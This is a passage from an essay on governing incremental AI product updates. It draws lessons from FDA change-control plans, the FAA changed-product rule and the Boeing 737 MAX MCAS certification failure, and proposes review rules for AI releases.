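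Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for changes to AI software has three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what results would count as a failure, and assesses the benefits and risks. This assessment has to cover each change on its own, the changes' effects on one another and their combined impact.

Suppose a maker has software that finds 90% of tumours and wants to retrain it every three months. The plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than the original. The maker could then release updates for years, but none could fall below the level the FDA approved. If the maker wanted the software to diagnose a different disease, it would have to apply again.

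The law also blocks one form of predicate creep. If a maker changes a device under its plan, any other device that uses it as a predicate must still be compared with the version the FDA originally cleared. Changes that the FDA didn't review individually therefore can't become the baseline for other devices.

For a product released in steps, advance approval would let reviewers see all the planned changes before the first one is released. The developer of the hypothetical assistant could have applied in January for web access, memory and email together, and reviewers would have had to ask what the three could do in combination. A developer that hid its plan would lose the benefit, because the approval covers only the changes it disclosed.

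The plans suit narrow changes with a measurable result, but the developer of a general AI model may not know months ahead what the model will be able to do. The developer could still get approval for a range of updates, such as any that keep the model below a stated score when it is tested with a stated set of tools. Any update outside that range would need a full review.

### The changed-product rule

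An aircraft maker needs a *type certificate*, the approval of a design by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maker can later amend the certificate instead of applying for a new one. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to that certificate in 2017.

Safety standards improve over time, and a maker might avoid the new ones through a series of small amendments. This had happened often enough that the FAA wrote a rule against it in 2000. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency needed the rule because incremental changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

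The rule sorts changes by size. A *substantial* change needs a new certificate. A *significant* change has to meet the latest standards, unless that would be impractical or add little safety. Other changes can usually meet the older standards. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Those assumptions are much like the ones that could be listed with a safety case for an AI product.

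To apply the rule under the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the maker sorts its proposed changes into related and unrelated groups and then judges whether each group is significant. For example, a larger engine and the stronger wing it requires belong in the same group. The maker also has to consider earlier relevant changes. Under the FAA's *AC 21.101-1* (2003), an older version of the guidance, the maker counted these from the last time the latest regulations were applied to the product.

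This is a better starting point than the FDA's because the count resets only when the product meets an up-to-date standard. A 510(k) clearance resets the count after a comparison with another device.

The rule requires less scrutiny of the product as a whole. The FAA revised the wording in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) so that a maker has to show compliance only for "the change and areas affected by the change". The agency said it had always intended this, and it is reasonable to want to avoid recertifying a whole aircraft because of a new door. But the maker then has to know which areas a change affects, which is hard when the change is software that can move the tail.

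### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older models (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down.

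Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect:

| | Original design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | at high speed | at high and low speed |
| Furthest movement each time | about 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What set it off | a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force | a steep angle to the airflow |

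The last row matters as much as the fourfold increase in movement. Under the original design, one faulty sensor couldn't normally activate MCAS, because the aircraft also had to be in a hard manoeuvre. Without that second condition, MCAS depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing had a reason for each step. The engines saved fuel, MCAS compensated for the engines, and the extension of MCAS dealt with a handling problem that pilots had found in tests. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system on the 737, much as DePuy had presented its larger hip implants as extra sizes.

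#### The analysis that stayed behind

Boeing had assessed early in the programme how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. It also considered the low-speed version and concluded that the danger was no greater, but it didn't send certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

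According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulator tests behind the assessment also left out the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. Boeing only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the test pilots had one problem to deal with. In a real failure, the same bad sensor reading would also shake the control column and trigger warnings about speed and altitude, so airline pilots would face several problems at once.

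Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed minutes after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

US standards already required that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be extremely improbable. A broken sensor is not extremely improbable, so the finished aircraft exceeded a fixed limit. Boeing missed this because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, and so it rated the failure as less severe.

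#### What the international review recommended

The FAA set up a panel with experts from NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine the 737 MAX's certification. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote the panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted. The information was spread over many documents, which made the whole system hard to follow. Polek (2019), in *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, reported that the panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's proposals properly.

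*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019) first recommends rewriting the changed-product rule so that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft system, including the pilots and the maintenance crew. It also recommends criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate.

The crucial change to the 737 MAX happened within one development programme, between an early analysis and the final approval, not across a long series of harmless aircraft that regulators approved one by one. The closest parallel in AI is a product that is safety-tested with an early version of a tool, which a team then gives wider permissions before launch. The approval would then be based on a system that no longer exists, even if nobody split up the change on purpose.

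Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle gets too steep. Reforming the changed-product rule has taken much longer. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in December 2020, and the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in April 2024. The committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Final Addendum* (July 2026) was still recommending new examples for the 2016 guidance, nearly seven years after the panel reported.

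### What an AI developer could copy

Three rules from these industries carry over to AI releases. None is enough alone, as the invented assistant shows:

| Rule | What happened without it | In the assistant's September review |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last full assessment against a fixed limit | the ASR relied on comparisons with earlier hips | compare with January's assistant, not August's |
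| Count all changes since then, including those that needed no review | aircraft drifted away from the standards of their day | list web access, memory and email together |
| Review the whole system again when one part gains power | MCAS outgrew its safety analysis | test what email allows a planted instruction to do |

Under the first two rules alone, the reviewers could still have judged each change separately, as the FDA's reviewers did with the features of the hip implant.

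The panel on the 737 MAX counted the pilots as part of the whole system because the safety analysis depended on how fast they would react. A review of an AI agent should likewise include the users who approve its actions.

A developer could also adopt the FDA's record-keeping with little extra work. Teams would have to write down why each small change needed no review and attach those notes to the next full assessment. Reviewers would then start with a history of the product and could see whether, say, twelve changes had all skipped review for the same reason.

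### Where the comparison fails

AI products change much faster than aircraft or medical devices. Fifty years separated the first 737 from the MAX, and the ASR's two clearances were almost three years apart. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. A developer that updates its model every month would have three more updates ready by the time it got an answer about the first. A review that takes months can work for a new flagship model or a major new permission, but smaller updates need something quicker, such as a range of changes that reviewers approved in advance.

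A harder problem is knowing what to measure in an AI model. A hip implant has one function, and a second operation is a clear sign that it has failed. Engineers could state in degrees how far MCAS could move an aircraft's stabilizer. A general AI model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't determine its abilities from a design document. Some of the worst harms also depend on attackers, who adapt to safeguards, unlike a hip joint or a faulty sensor.

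Failures are also easier to count in the older industries. Australia's registry covered all conventional hip replacements, so doctors could see within about nine months that the ASR was doing worse than the rest. Investigators examine every airliner crash. AI developers have no comparable register of how often their products helped someone plan an attack, and people who got such help have strong reasons to hide it.

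The FDA and FAA can also refuse a product, though they use that power imperfectly, whereas most AI release reviews happen inside the company that wants to sell the product. The MAX shows the risk of internal review too, because Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the international panel found signs that they faced undue pressure.

AI developers can reverse a change to a model on their own servers more easily than a device maker can replace an implant. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, whereas people with a faulty hip implant needed another operation. This is a reason to accept a lighter review for such changes, though not for published weights.
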